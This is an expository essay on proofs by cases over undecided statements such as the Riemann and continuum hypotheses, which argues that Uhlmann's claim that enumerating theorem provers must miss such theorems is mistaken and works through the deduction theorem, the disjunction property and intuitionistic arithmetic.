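Mathematicians can use a statement in a proof without knowing whether it is true. In a proof by cases, they derive the conclusion y from some statement x and again from ¬x. By excluded middle, the classical law that "x or not x" holds for every statement x, one of the two assumptions is true, so y holds. A formal derivation of this kind contains the lines x → y and ¬x → y and ends with y, but neither x nor ¬x has to appear as a line of its own.

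The usual classroom example is whether an irrational number raised to an irrational power can be rational. Let s be √2^√2. If s is rational, the answer is yes, because √2 is irrational. If s is irrational, raising it to the power √2 gives √2^(√2 × √2) = √2² = 2, so the answer is again yes.

The argument doesn't produce a definite example, because it leaves open whether the base should be √2 or s. Intuitionists reject it for that reason, since they want a proof of existence to supply the object. According to the encyclopedia article *Law of excluded middle*, they generally accept the law for finite collections but not for infinite ones such as the natural numbers. Asking whether s is rational involves an infinite collection, because it means asking whether any of infinitely many fractions equals s.

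We now know that s is irrational, so the second case holds. This follows from a theorem that Alexander Gelfond and Theodor Schneider independently proved in 1934. There is also a much easier proof, without cases, that an irrational number raised to an irrational power can be rational. The number log₂ 9 is irrational, since if it were p/q for positive integers p and q, then 2^p would equal 9^q, and an even number would equal an odd one. And √2 raised to the power log₂ 9 is 3.

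### Littlewood's theorem on the primes

In 1914 the English mathematician J. E. Littlewood argued by cases on a conjecture that nobody could then settle. His theorem concerns the logarithmic integral li(x), the area under the curve 1/ln t from 0 to x, which is a very good estimate of π(x), the number of primes up to x. There are 78,498 primes below a million, and the estimate is about 78,628. Littlewood proved that the difference π(x) − li(x) changes sign infinitely often, even though the estimate is also too high at every larger x in the tables of primes.

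His proof relies on a formula that Bernhard Riemann published in 1859. It expresses the count of primes as li(x) plus corrections, most of which come from the non-trivial zeros of the zeta function, a function of complex numbers that encodes the primes. The correction from a zero with real part β behaves like a wave whose height grows like x^β/ln x. The Riemann hypothesis states that every non-trivial zero has real part 1/2, which would make the height of every wave grow like √x/ln x.

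The number of primes up to x also has a steady shortfall below li(x) of roughly √x/ln x. This is about half the number of prime squares up to x, because in Riemann's formula the square of each prime counts as half a prime.

Suppose the Riemann hypothesis is false. Then some zero lies off the line where the real part is 1/2, and because the zeros are symmetric about that line, some zero has a real part greater than 1/2. The wave from that zero grows faster than the shortfall. A short argument shows that the other waves can't cancel it permanently, so π(x) − li(x) keeps changing sign.

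If the hypothesis is instead true, the waves and the shortfall grow at the same rate, and the tallest single wave is only about a seventh of the shortfall. π(x) can therefore overtake li(x) only where many waves peak together. Littlewood showed that this happens at arbitrarily large x, where π(x) − li(x) reaches at least a fixed multiple of √x · ln ln ln x/ln x. At other values of x, the difference goes equally far below zero.

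The encyclopedia article *Riemann hypothesis* gives the length of each part of the proof in A. E. Ingham's 1932 textbook. The part that assumes the hypothesis is false takes about half a page, and the part that assumes it is true takes about a dozen pages.

A proof of this kind gives little information about where the first change of sign occurs. Stanley Skewes showed in 1933 that it comes before 10^(10^(10^34)) if the Riemann hypothesis is true. He did not publish a bound that avoids this assumption until 1955, and it was far larger. Kohlenbach (2002) notes that Georg Kreisel indicated in the 1950s how to extract bounds from Littlewood's proof.

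### Gauss's class numbers

Every whole number factors into primes in only one way, but this can fail in larger number systems. Among numbers of the form a + b√−5, for example, 6 is both 2 × 3 and (1 + √−5)(1 − √−5), and none of these factors splits further. The class number h measures how badly unique factorization fails. It is 1 when factorization is unique, and 2 for the system with √−5. Every system built in this way from the square root of a negative number (an imaginary quadratic field) also has a size d, the absolute value of its discriminant. Carl Friedrich Gauss conjectured in 1801 that only finitely many of these fields have any given class number. One way to prove this is to show that h grows beyond every bound as d grows.

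The proof uses relatives of the zeta function called Dirichlet L-functions. The generalized Riemann hypothesis makes the same claim about their zeros as the Riemann hypothesis makes about the zeros of zeta. Each imaginary quadratic field has an L-function of its own. *Riemann hypothesis* gives this sequence of results:

| Year | Who | Assumption | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1918 | Erich Hecke | The generalized hypothesis holds for the L-function of every imaginary quadratic field | h is greater than C√d/ln d, for some fixed C above 0 |
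| 1933 | Max Deuring | The Riemann hypothesis is false | h is greater than 1 once d is large enough |
| 1934 | Louis Mordell | The Riemann hypothesis is false | h grows beyond every bound |
| 1934 | Hans Heilbronn | The generalized hypothesis fails for the L-function of at least one imaginary quadratic field | h grows beyond every bound |

Hecke's and Mordell's results together don't prove Gauss's conjecture, because neither covers the case where the Riemann hypothesis is true but the generalized hypothesis fails for one of Hecke's L-functions. Heilbronn completed the proof by assuming exactly the negation of Hecke's assumption. Assuming only that the generalized hypothesis fails somewhere would not have been enough, because it also covers L-functions unrelated to these fields. Kenneth Ireland and Michael Rosen call the method of proof "truly amazing" in their number theory textbook.

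In 1935 Carl Siegel proved a stronger result without assuming either hypothesis or its negation. But his proof gives no way to calculate the constant in his bound, so mathematicians could not use it to show that a list of the fields with a given class number was complete.

### Two examples to correct

Uhlmann's short list of historical proofs by cases includes both of these theorems. It also includes a bound on Euler's function φ(n), which counts the numbers up to n that share no factor with n. He attributes the bound to Paul Erdős and Jean-Louis Nicolas in 1975, but the paper he cites is about the distribution of superabundant numbers, whose divisors have an unusually large sum. The bound is due to Nicolas alone, who proved in a 1983 paper that n/φ(n) is greater than e^γ ln ln n for infinitely many n, where γ is Euler's constant, about 0.577.

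Nicolas considered the numbers 2, 2 × 3, 2 × 3 × 5 and so on, the products of the first k primes. If the Riemann hypothesis is true, the inequality holds for all of them. If the hypothesis is false, the inequality holds for infinitely many of them and fails for infinitely many others. Either way, infinitely many n satisfy the inequality.

Fermat's Last Theorem doesn't belong on the list in the same sense. Uhlmann cites a blog post for the claim that Andrew Wiles proved it by this method. Wiles's proof does divide into cases, but the cases are kinds of elliptic curve, which are curves given by certain cubic equations. Kenneth Ribet had shown that a counterexample to Fermat's claim would yield a curve that matches no modular form, a highly symmetric kind of function. Wiles proved that every curve of the relevant kind does match one. For most curves he used the points of order 3, and where these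 fail a technical condition he used the points of order 5. Both kinds of curve exist, and a finite calculation shows which kind a given curve is. No step depends on a statement that nobody had settled. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) reported that Anthropic formalized the theorem in Lean at about the start of September 2026, so anyone can now inspect a complete formal derivation.

### The Riemann hypothesis is now a theorem

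On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Anthropic's AI model Claude. He published it only as Lean code, about 17 million lines long. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a joint statement by the people who maintain Lean and its mathematical library, certified the next day that the statement and the proof were correct. Dozens of people had compiled the code. Two independent tools confirmed that the proved theorem is exactly the library's own statement of the hypothesis, and several proof checkers in different programming languages accepted the derivation.

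The proof also covers the generalized hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that his own checks finished without errors and that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. On 25 November Luke Sernau, with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a version of about 76,000 lines. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, expected that understanding the argument would take some time.

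The dozen pages of Littlewood's proof that assume the hypothesis are therefore now enough to prove the theorem, and the half page that assumes its negation is unnecessary because the negation is false. The same goes for Nicolas's inequality, which holds for every product of the first k primes. For class numbers, Hecke's half is enough and, unlike Siegel's theorem, it gives a constant C that one can calculate.

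The proof by cases is still much shorter. A derivation of Littlewood's theorem that avoided the half page would have to include a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which takes 76,000 lines even in the shortened version, so someone who wants only Littlewood's theorem has no reason to settle the hypothesis first.

The Riemann hypothesis was undecided for 167 years because mathematicians had neither proved nor disproved it. Whether a statement is undecidable depends on a system's axioms and rules, and further effort can't change that. Failed attempts are weak evidence of undecidability. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* reported that Claude had made a serious attempt at the Riemann hypothesis and failed, though it had improved a lower bound on the share of zeros that satisfy it. The hypothesis was proved little more than three months later.

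Guy Robin proved in 1984 that the Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to the claim that, for every whole number n above 5040, the sum of the divisors of n is less than e^γ n ln ln n. If the hypothesis were false, some n would break the inequality, and a finite calculation would show it. Any system strong enough to carry out that calculation and prove Robin's theorem would then refute the hypothesis. So if such a system could neither prove nor refute the hypothesis, the hypothesis would be true, and a proof that it was undecidable in that system would also prove the hypothesis.

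### A statement that the axioms of set theory cannot settle

A set is countable if one can list its members as a first, a second, a third and so on. Georg Cantor showed in the nineteenth century that the real numbers are not countable, so there are more of them than whole numbers. The continuum hypothesis is the claim that no set of real numbers has a size in between, so every uncountable set of real numbers has as many members as the whole real line.

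If the usual axioms of set theory, Zermelo–Fraenkel with the axiom of choice (ZFC), are consistent, they neither prove nor refute the continuum hypothesis. Callard and Yourgrau (2026) point out in *Who Proved the Independence of the Continuum Hypothesis?* that people usually credit Paul Cohen with this result, although he proved only half of it. Gödel had shown by 1939 that ZFC cannot disprove the hypothesis, and Cohen showed in 1963 that ZFC cannot prove it.

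Epstein (2002), in a post to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics, described a theorem of ZFC with a very quick proof by cases on the continuum hypothesis. The theorem says that some chain of countable sets of real numbers has a union that is not Borel. A chain is a family of sets in which, of any two, one contains the other. Borel sets are the sets of real numbers that one can build from intervals by repeatedly taking complements and countable unions, and they include almost every set that comes up in ordinary analysis.

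A chain with only countably many members is not enough, because its union is countable and every countable set is Borel. The countable ordinals, which are those with only countably many ordinals below them, provide the longer chain the proof needs. There are uncountably many of them, and no uncountable set is smaller than the set they form. The continuum hypothesis is equivalent to the statement that there are exactly as many real numbers as countable ordinals. Epstein only outlined the proof, but both halves are easy to fill in.

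Suppose the continuum hypothesis is true. Then we can pair off the real numbers with the countable ordinals. Take any set N of real numbers that is not Borel. Such a set exists because there are only as many Borel sets as real numbers, but there are more sets of real numbers than real numbers. For each countable ordinal α, let N(α) contain the members of N whose partners are below α. Each N(α) is countable, and the sets form a chain because they grow with α. Their union is N, which is not Borel.

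Suppose the continuum hypothesis is false. Assign a different real number to each countable ordinal, and let M be the set of real numbers used. For each countable ordinal α, let M(α) be the set of numbers assigned to ordinals below α. These sets are countable, and they form a chain whose union is M. M is uncountable, but it has fewer members than the real line because the hypothesis is false. Pavel Alexandrov and Felix Hausdorff proved in 1916 that every uncountable Borel set has as many members as the real line, so M is not Borel.

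Neither construction is certain to work by itself. If the hypothesis is false, the pairing that produces the sets N(α) doesn't exist. If it is true, M might be the whole real line, which is Borel. ZFC proves that one of the two constructions succeeds but not which one, and mathematicians can settle that only by adopting new axioms.

### The same theorem without cases

In *excluded middle in ZFC*, Black (2002), another reader of the list, took Epstein's example to be a theorem whose proof requires excluded middle for the continuum hypothesis. On the same day, in *dichotomies/constructivity*, the logician Friedman (2002) showed that this isn't required by giving a quick proof that doesn't mention the hypothesis.

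Friedman used real numbers as codes for orderings. The positions of the 1s after the point in a number's binary expansion form a set of whole numbers. A fixed way of numbering pairs turns this set into a set of pairs. A set of pairs can describe an ordering by containing (m, n) when m comes before n. Some real numbers code well-orderings, which are orderings in which every non-empty set has a first member. Each well-ordering of whole numbers has the same shape as exactly one countable ordinal, and every countable ordinal has many codes.

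Choose one code for each countable ordinal, and let A be the set of chosen codes. For each countable ordinal α, the codes in A for ordinals below α form a countable set. These sets form a chain, and their union is A.

It remains to show that A is not Borel, which Friedman took from classical descriptive set theory. The proof uses the boundedness theorem for analytic sets, which are the continuous images of Borel sets and include the Borel sets. By this theorem, if every member of an analytic set codes a well-ordering, then some countable ordinal is larger than all the ordinals its members code. A contains codes for arbitrarily large countable ordinals, so it is not analytic and hence not Borel.

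The boundedness theorem is proved by contradiction. Suppose an analytic set B contained only codes of well-orderings, with no countable ordinal above them all. Then an ordering of whole numbers would be a well-ordering exactly when it fits inside an ordering coded by some member of B. The set of all codes of well-orderings would therefore be analytic, but Nikolai Luzin and Wacław Sierpiński had shown that it is not.

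Friedman's set A works whether the continuum hypothesis is true or false. Epstein's proof needs less background, since it uses only the sizes of sets, while Friedman's depends on a theorem about definability. Both proofs use the axiom of choice.

Uhlmann's remaining example is a series of results about the Stone–Čech compactification, a way of adding points to a space to make it compact, but he names no particular theorem. Some of the best-known work on the points it adds to the whole numbers uses the continuum hypothesis but doesn't argue by cases. In 1956 Walter Rudin assumed the hypothesis and proved that these new points don't all look alike from within the space they form. In 1967 Zdeněk Frolík proved the same thing without any extra hypothesis.

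Friedman thought that number theory probably has genuine examples of proof by cases, and he considered the effect of excluding them by requiring constructive proofs. That would be unreasonable in set theory, which is nonconstructive from the start, but it might make sense in number theory. Even there, he noted, some trivial theorems have no constructive proof. One is that every polynomial with integer coefficients attains a value of least magnitude over the integers. The classical proof takes one line, because the magnitudes are whole numbers and any non-empty collection of whole numbers has a least member. But the least magnitude is 0 exactly when the polynomial has an integer zero, so a method for finding it could also be used to decide whether such a zero exists. Yuri Matiyasevich completed a proof in 1970 that no algorithm can decide this for every polynomial.

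The same work lets us rewrite Rosser's undecidable sentence for ZFC as the statement that one particular polynomial has no integer zero. If ZFC is consistent, it proves that this polynomial has a value of least magnitude, but it neither proves nor refutes that this magnitude is 0.

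## Do enumerating provers miss theorems that are proved by cases?

A fair program with the ordinary rules of classical logic lists all theorems proved by cases on a statement that the axioms can't settle, such as Epstein's. Uhlmann claims that a bottom-up list has to leave these theorems out, but that is true only of programs with fewer rules.

### The definitions and the proof

Uhlmann writes the inference as (x ∨ ¬x) → y, where ∨ means "or", and calls it "LEM-based inference" (LBI), where LEM is the law of excluded middle. He calls a system LBI-accepting if, for any formula y and any proposition x, y is a theorem whenever (x ∨ ¬x) → y is a valid inference. His Main Theorem is that no system can be both recursively enumerable and LBI-accepting.

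In the proof, if the enumerable system proves x or ¬x, LBI is redundant, because the system can get y from whichever it has proved. If x is undecidable, he says, (x ∨ ¬x) → y can't be a theorem because neither x nor ¬x is a theorem, so the system can't deduce y. A system that accepts LBI would still have y as a theorem, so he concludes that the two systems can't be the same.

Versions of the note differ on how much this result matters. In one, Uhlmann disclaims any significant practical or theoretical implications. In another, he writes that the consequences are "not inconsequential artifacts of minor technicalities". There he infers that Gödel's incompleteness theorems apply only to a fairly narrow class of systems, such as intuitionistic ones, and that fully automated general theorem proving is either impossible or needs a general artificial intelligence to decide which theorems to pursue.

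### Listing y without settling x

A system with three axioms is enough to test the Main Theorem:

- x → y
- ¬x → y
- (x → y) → ((¬x → y) → y)

The third axiom expresses proof by cases as a single statement. It is a tautology, meaning it is true whatever x and y are. The only rule is modus ponens, and the program works in rounds as before.

| Round | New on the list | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
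| 0 | the three axioms | |
| 1 | (¬x → y) → y | the first and third axioms |
| 2 | y | ¬x → y and the line from round 1 |
| 3 | nothing | every application repeats an earlier line |

The finished list has five statements. It includes y, but neither x nor ¬x.

Larger systems don't need to add the third axiom, because they can derive it. It is number 2.61 in *Principia Mathematica*, the treatise in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell tried to derive mathematics from logic. The entry *pm2.61* in Metamath Proof Explorer, an online library of computer-checked proofs, derives it from three patterns of logical axioms and modus ponens. The idea is that if y were false, x would be false too, by x → y, and then ¬x → y would make y true. So ¬y → y, and y follows.

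The same library, Metamath Proof Explorer, has a ready-made rule for proof by cases, *pm2.61i*, and several hundred of its theorems cite it directly. One of them is the theorem that an irrational number raised to an irrational power can be rational, the classroom example Uhlmann uses to introduce LBI.

There is a shorter route when (x ∨ ¬x) → y is already on the list. One use of modus ponens then gives y, provided that x ∨ ¬x is on the list as well. It will be, since Metamath Proof Explorer's *exmid* proves it as a theorem for every statement x. In a system whose only connectives are → and ¬, "a ∨ b" is an abbreviation of ¬a → b. So x ∨ ¬x stands for ¬x → ¬x, which is a case of the law that every statement implies itself. *luk pmproofs*, a collection of formal derivations, gets that law in five lines from three axiom patterns devised by the Polish logician Jan Łukasiewicz:

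| Line | Statement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (¬w → w) → w | axiom |
| 2 | w → (¬w → w) | axiom |
| 3 | (w → (¬w → w)) → (((¬w → w) → w) → (w → w)) | axiom |
| 4 | ((¬w → w) → w) → (w → w) | lines 2 and 3 |
| 5 | w → w | lines 1 and 4 |

Putting ¬x in place of w turns the last line into x ∨ ¬x. The derivation doesn't depend on what x means, so the program can carry it out as easily when x is the continuum hypothesis as when x is 0 = 0. A fair program therefore lists y by one route or the other.

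### Where the proof goes wrong

The mistake is in the second half of the proof, where x is undecidable. Uhlmann reasons that (x ∨ ¬x) → y isn't a theorem because neither x nor ¬x is one. But (x ∨ ¬x) → 0 = 0 is a theorem of arithmetic for every x, decidable or not, because the axiom pattern a → (b → a) lets a program put any condition in front of a theorem. More importantly, y can be a theorem even when x and ¬x are not. Modus ponens needs x ∨ ¬x as a single line, and the proof assumes that a program can list this line only after it has listed x or ¬x.

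That assumption is false in classical logic, as the five-line derivation shows. It does fit intuitionistic logic, where, according to Metamath Proof Explorer, excluded middle holds for a particular statement only if that statement is decidable. (Logicians call the underlying feature the disjunction property.)

Gödel's theorems can apply to systems with LBI, although Uhlmann concludes otherwise. Gödel named *Principia Mathematica* in the title of his 1931 paper, and that work contains both excluded middle and the tautology for proof by cases. Uhlmann also suggests that a Gödel sentence G might follow by cases on some undecidable statement R, which would invalidate Gödel's argument. If a consistent system F that meets the conditions of Gödel's theorem proved both R → G and ¬R → G, it would prove G by the derivation above. Gödel showed that F does not prove G, so no such R exists for F.

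The note also makes a smaller mistake. It says that because x or ¬x must be true, *either* x → y *or* ¬x → y must be true. A proof by cases needs both: Metamath Proof Explorer's *jaob* proves that (a ∨ b) → y is equivalent to a → y *and* b → y together. The version with "or" is true for any x and y, as Metamath Proof Explorer's *pm5.11* proves, so it gives no information about y. For example, let x be "7 is even" and y be "7 is divisible by 4". Then x → y is true because x is false, but y is false too. Metamath Proof Explorer's *pm4.79* proves that "a → y or b → y" is equivalent to "a and b together imply y". When b is ¬a, this means only that y follows from a contradiction.

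A system that accepted y based on the "or" version would prove every statement in its language. The historical proofs that Uhlmann cites for the primes and for class numbers establish both implications, so the slip doesn't affect them.

### What "valid" could mean

By definition, y must be a theorem of an LBI-accepting system whenever (x ∨ ¬x) → y is a "valid inference", but Uhlmann doesn't say what makes an inference valid. The Main Theorem might still be true under some meaning of "valid".

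If "valid" means that the system itself derives (x ∨ ¬x) → y, then any system with classical logic and modus ponens is LBI-accepting, because it also derives x ∨ ¬x. A program can list the theorems of many such systems, so the Main Theorem is false under this definition.

If "valid" is defined by truth instead, the cases make no difference to the definition. Since x ∨ ¬x is true in every structure, (x ∨ ¬x) → y is true in exactly the structures where y is true, so the definition requires only that every valid y be a theorem. If "valid" means true in every structure that satisfies the axioms, a first-order system with a complete calculus meets this requirement by Gödel's completeness theorem, and a program can list the system's theorems if it can list its axioms. The Main Theorem is therefore false on this reading too.

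It becomes true for arithmetic if "valid" means true in the standard model, because an LBI-accepting system would then have to prove every truth of arithmetic. But Gödel showed in 1931 that no program can list all those truths, and his result does not depend on proof by cases.

### A program that does miss y

The claim is correct for a program whose only axioms are x → y and ¬x → y and whose only rule is modus ponens. The program applies an implication only when its condition is already on the list, a method called forward chaining on facts. Since neither x nor ¬x is on the list, the program derives nothing in round 1 and stops with just the two axioms. But y is true in every structure that satisfies both axioms, so a person would say that the program had missed it.

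The program has nevertheless listed every theorem of the system it was given. That system has no derivation of y, just as the first toy system had none of p → r. When the tautology is added to the axioms, the same program lists y in round 2, so the gap comes from the rules and axioms, not from enumeration. Nor does it come from x being unsettled, since x and ¬x are missing from both lists.

The same thing can happen when the argument from x to y takes several steps. Suppose the axioms are x → p, p → y and ¬x → y. A person would assume x, infer p and then y, and notice that y also follows from ¬x. But p holds only under the assumption x, so it isn't a theorem. A program that derives new theorems from the axioms and earlier theorems using modus ponens alone, without logical axioms or temporary assumptions, therefore never reaches y.

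### Turning assumptions into listed theorems

Mathematicians often make temporary assumptions, but a bottom-up list of theorems has no entries for statements that hold only under those assumptions. The deduction theorem closes this gap. If B can be derived from certain axioms together with an extra assumption A, then A → B can be derived from the axioms alone. Conversely, adding the lines A and B to a derivation of A → B gives a derivation of B from the axioms and A.

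Franks, in *The Deduction Theorem (before and after Herbrand)*, gives a proof that also works as a recipe. It needs modus ponens and only two patterns of logical axioms:

- a → (b → a)
- (a → (b → c)) → ((a → b) → (a → c))

The recipe goes through the derivation that assumes x and puts "x →" in front of each line. If the line is an axiom a, the first pattern gives a → (x → a), and modus ponens gives x → a. If the line is the assumption x itself, the new line is x → x, which takes five lines to derive. Otherwise the line is a formula c derived by modus ponens from earlier lines b and b → c. The program has already derived x → b and x → (b → c), so it writes the second pattern with x, b and c and uses modus ponens twice to get x → c.

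| Under the assumption x | On the list of theorems |
|---|---|
| x | x → x |
| x → p | x → (x → p) |
| p | x → p |
| p → y | x → (p → y) |
| y | x → y |

Every line on the right is a theorem, whether or not x is ever proved or disproved. Once x → y is on the list, ¬x → y and the tautology give y as before. The recipe can be wasteful. In this example it derives x → p, which was already an axiom.

In the same way, an enumerator can handle the dozen pages of Littlewood's proof that assume the Riemann hypothesis, by making each line a theorem that begins "if the Riemann hypothesis is true, then". In first-order logic, if the system has a rule for passing from F(n) to "for every n, F(n)", the derivation must not apply it to a variable that the assumption leaves unspecified. The Riemann hypothesis and the continuum hypothesis have no such variables, so the restriction doesn't affect proofs by cases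 on them.

The proof is usually credited to Jacques Herbrand, who included it in his 1930 thesis. Tarski said he had known the result since 1921, and Franks sees no reason to doubt him. Gottlob Frege's logic of 1879 already had both axiom patterns, but Frege never proved the theorem. Franks suggests that he didn't think the link between assumptions and implications needed proof. In 1934–35 Gerhard Gentzen made the move from "B, assuming A" to A → B a basic rule of a system called natural deduction. A program can enumerate that system directly by listing each entry with the assumptions it depends on. The theorems are the entries with no assumptions left.

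The recipe replaces the assumption with five lines and every other line with three, so a derivation of n lines grows to at most 3n + 2. An assumption made inside another assumption requires a second pass, which roughly triples the length again. Metamath describes this exponential growth in a discussion of how to convert a proof of the tautology used here, and estimates that the standard method might produce several thousand steps.

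Software can do the conversion and then shorten the result. Discher (2026), in *Application for a Computing Time Project on the RWTH Compute Cluster*, describes a feature that converts natural deduction proofs into derivations from axioms that use a rule based on modus ponens. He wrote natural deduction proofs by hand for seven axioms, each of which alone generates all of classical propositional logic, and the program turned them into derivations of each axiom from each of the others. After compression, the 42 derivations had 102,278 steps in total.

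### What an enumerator with logical axioms costs

Uhlmann is right that a program moving only from one established fact to the next may be unable to find a proof by cases. Students often picture a prover this way, and his example shows that such a program needs some way to reason from statements it hasn't established. He is also right that a complete list of theorems may be of little use. He compares it to generating every possible image of a given size, which would include all the good pictures but wouldn't show anyone where they are.

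The program with two axioms stops at once, whereas one with patterns of logical axioms never stops, and most of what it lists has nothing to do with y. xamidi has built an enumerator of this kind for propositional logic in *pmGenerator*, the software that Discher develops. It combines modus ponens with a search for the most general formulas that fit the rule, so a single entry covers infinitely many statements of the same form. It covers every consequence of the axioms, and only computing power limits how far it gets. Two uses of modus ponens are enough to prove that every statement implies itself, and with it excluded middle.

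After that the list more than triples in size with every two additional steps. In the program's default system, the file of results with derivations of up to 29 steps is about 0.74 gigabytes, and the file for up to 33 steps is 8.4 gigabytes. Filtering the redundant entries out of the larger file took about 110,000 hours of processor-core time.

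## How close is the missed theorem to a Gödel sentence?

A program that only chains facts misses y when neither x nor ¬x is on its list. Uhlmann relies on Gödel to show that such an x exists, and the comparison with Gödel is exact up to that point. But the missed theorem is y, which is a much more ordinary statement than a Gödel sentence.

### The disjunction property

A theory has the disjunction property if, whenever it proves "A or B" for sentences A and B (formulas with no free variables), it proves A or it proves B. A consistent theory with classical logic has this property exactly when it is complete.

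Suppose the theory has the disjunction property. Classical logic proves x ∨ ¬x for every sentence x, so the theory proves x or it proves ¬x, and is therefore complete. Now suppose instead that the theory is complete and proves A ∨ B. If it does not prove A, it proves ¬A, and B follows from ¬A and A ∨ B. So it proves A or it proves B.

The restriction to sentences matters. Peano arithmetic proves "n is even or n is odd" for an unspecified n, but it doesn't prove "n is even", because that would amount to proving that every number is even.

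Gödel's theorem in Rosser's form says that a consistent theory is incomplete if it includes Robinson arithmetic and a program can list its theorems. Such a theory therefore lacks the disjunction property, because for some sentence x it proves "x or not x" but proves neither x nor not x. Forward chaining on facts fails to carry out a proof by cases on x exactly when x is such a sentence, because the program has neither x nor not x as a fact to trigger a rule.

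Adding axioms to arithmetic never removes every undecidable sentence, so settling each x with a new axiom cannot generally replace a rule that allows proof by cases.

### Comparing y with G

Let F be a theory with classical logic that includes Robinson arithmetic, proves only true statements about the natural numbers, and whose theorems a program can list. Let G be its Gödel sentence, and let y be a theorem that F proves by cases on a sentence x that is undecidable in F.

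| | The missed theorem y | The Gödel sentence G |
|---|---|---|
| Derivation in F | A finite one | None |
| Where it is true | In every structure that satisfies F's axioms | In the standard model, but not in every structure that satisfies F's axioms |
| Why a list lacks it | The program has fewer rules than F | F's axioms do not imply it |
| Remedy | One rule or axiom pattern, which works for every x and y | G as a new axiom, which produces a theory with its own Gödel sentence |

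F doesn't prove G, so by Gödel's completeness theorem there is a structure in which F's axioms are true and G is false. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, such a structure must contain an object that satisfies the formula for "codes a derivation of G". That object can't be an ordinary number such as 0, 1 or 2, because F refutes the formula for each of them. It comes after all the ordinary numbers, so it doesn't code a derivation that anyone could write down.

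The sentence x may also be true in one structure and false in another, but y is true in both. It may be true for a different reason in each, as with the two constructions in Epstein's theorem about chains of countable sets.

### A proof by cases on G

A mathematician can use G itself as x. Anything F proves by cases on G is a theorem of F, so a fair enumerator with F's axioms and rules lists it.

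For example, let y be the statement "there is a number m such that, if some number codes a derivation of G, then m does". If G is true, no number codes a derivation of G, so any m will do. If G is false, some number codes a derivation of G, and we can take that number as m. Both arguments can be carried out in F, so F proves y.

F proves that a suitable m exists, but there is no particular number that it proves suitable. Suppose it proved that 7 is suitable. F also proves, by a finite check, that 7 does not code a derivation of G, so it would prove that no number does. F proves that this is equivalent to G, so it would prove G, which it doesn't. The same argument works for every other number.

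### Arithmetic without excluded middle

Intuitionists reject excluded middle for infinite collections. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intuitionistic Logic*, the Dutch mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer argued in 1908 that people had abstracted the law from finite situations and then extended it without justification. Intuitionistic arithmetic, also called Heyting arithmetic after Brouwer's student Arend Heyting, has the same axioms about numbers as Peano arithmetic, including induction, but a weaker logic. Peano arithmetic therefore proves everything it proves.

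In 1945 Stephen Kleene proved that intuitionistic arithmetic has the disjunction property, meaning that whenever it proves A ∨ B, it proves A or proves B. Let G be the Gödel sentence of Peano arithmetic. If intuitionistic arithmetic proved G ∨ ¬G, it would prove G or prove ¬G, and Peano arithmetic would prove the same sentence. Peano arithmetic proves neither, so G ∨ ¬G is not a theorem of intuitionistic arithmetic.

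Intuitionistic arithmetic doesn't refute G ∨ ¬G either. Suppose G ∨ ¬G were false. Then G would be false, because G implies G ∨ ¬G. But ¬G also implies G ∨ ¬G, which contradicts the supposition. This argument proves ¬¬(G ∨ ¬G) without using excluded middle, but intuitionists don't accept removing the two negations.

The statement y, which says that a suitable m exists, is also missing. If intuitionistic arithmetic proved y, it would prove it for a particular m, and by the argument about 7 it would prove G, which it can't. Peano arithmetic proves y by cases on an undecidable sentence, but no enumerator for intuitionistic arithmetic lists y. In this example, Uhlmann is right that the list lacks a theorem proved by cases, but y is a theorem only of Peano arithmetic, the stronger system.

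Intuitionistic arithmetic has the disjunction property but is incomplete, because Gödel's theorem applies to it too. The equivalence between the disjunction property and completeness therefore depends on excluded middle. The proof that the disjunction property implies completeness starts from x ∨ ¬x, so it fails in intuitionistic logic.

Intuitionistic arithmetic proves some cases of excluded middle. *Friedman's A-Translation* (Selinger, 1992) proves by induction that every number n satisfies "n = 0 or n ≠ 0". This holds for 0 because 0 = 0, and for every successor because no successor is 0. Any statement without quantifiers can be written as f(n) = 0 for some computable function f, so excluded middle holds for all of these statements. Intuitionistic arithmetic therefore proves that every number k either codes a derivation of G or does not. But it can't prove that either some number codes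 a derivation of G or none does.

### Where the two arithmetics agree

Losing excluded middle has no effect on a large and important class of theorems. Suppose a program can compute the function f by a calculation of predictable length. If Peano arithmetic proves that for every m there is an n such that f(m, n) = 0, then intuitionistic arithmetic proves it too. The equation f(m, n) = 0 can express any property that a program can check by such a calculation. The class therefore includes the theorem that there are infinitely many primes, which can be stated as "for every m there is a prime n that is at least m".

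Grathwohl (2013), in *The Computational Content of Classical Proofs*, credits the result to Georg Kreisel in 1958, and Fujiwara (2021), in *Conservation theorems on semi-classical arithmetic*, traces one proof to Gödel's work from the same year. Friedman (1978), in *Classically and intuitionistically provably recursive functions*, found a much simpler proof that changes a classical derivation into an intuitionistic one in two stages.

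Let A be the statement "there is an n such that f(m, n) = 0", with m unspecified, and suppose Peano arithmetic proves A. The first stage puts ¬¬ in front of every equation, every "or" and every "there is" in the derivation. Excluded middle, x ∨ ¬x, becomes a statement of the form ¬¬(x ∨ ¬x), which intuitionistic logic proves by the argument used above for G. Each induction axiom becomes another induction axiom. The other steps also remain valid, so intuitionistic arithmetic proves the translation of A. Intuitionistic arithmetic also proves excluded middle for equations, so it can remove the ¬¬ in front of the equation, leaving ¬¬A.

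The second stage removes the remaining ¬¬. In intuitionistic logic, ¬A is short for A → ⊥, where ⊥ is an absurd statement such as 0 = 1. So ¬¬A is (A → ⊥) → ⊥. The only thing the logic assumes about ⊥ is that every statement follows from it. Friedman replaced ⊥ with A throughout the derivation, and replaced every other equation E with "E or A", so that every statement in the new derivation follows from A. The axioms of arithmetic remain provable after this change. The last line becomes

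(A′ → A) → A,

where A′ is the statement "there is an n such that f(m, n) = 0 or A". But A′ → A is easy to prove, because either A holds already or the number n shows that it does. Modus ponens then gives A.

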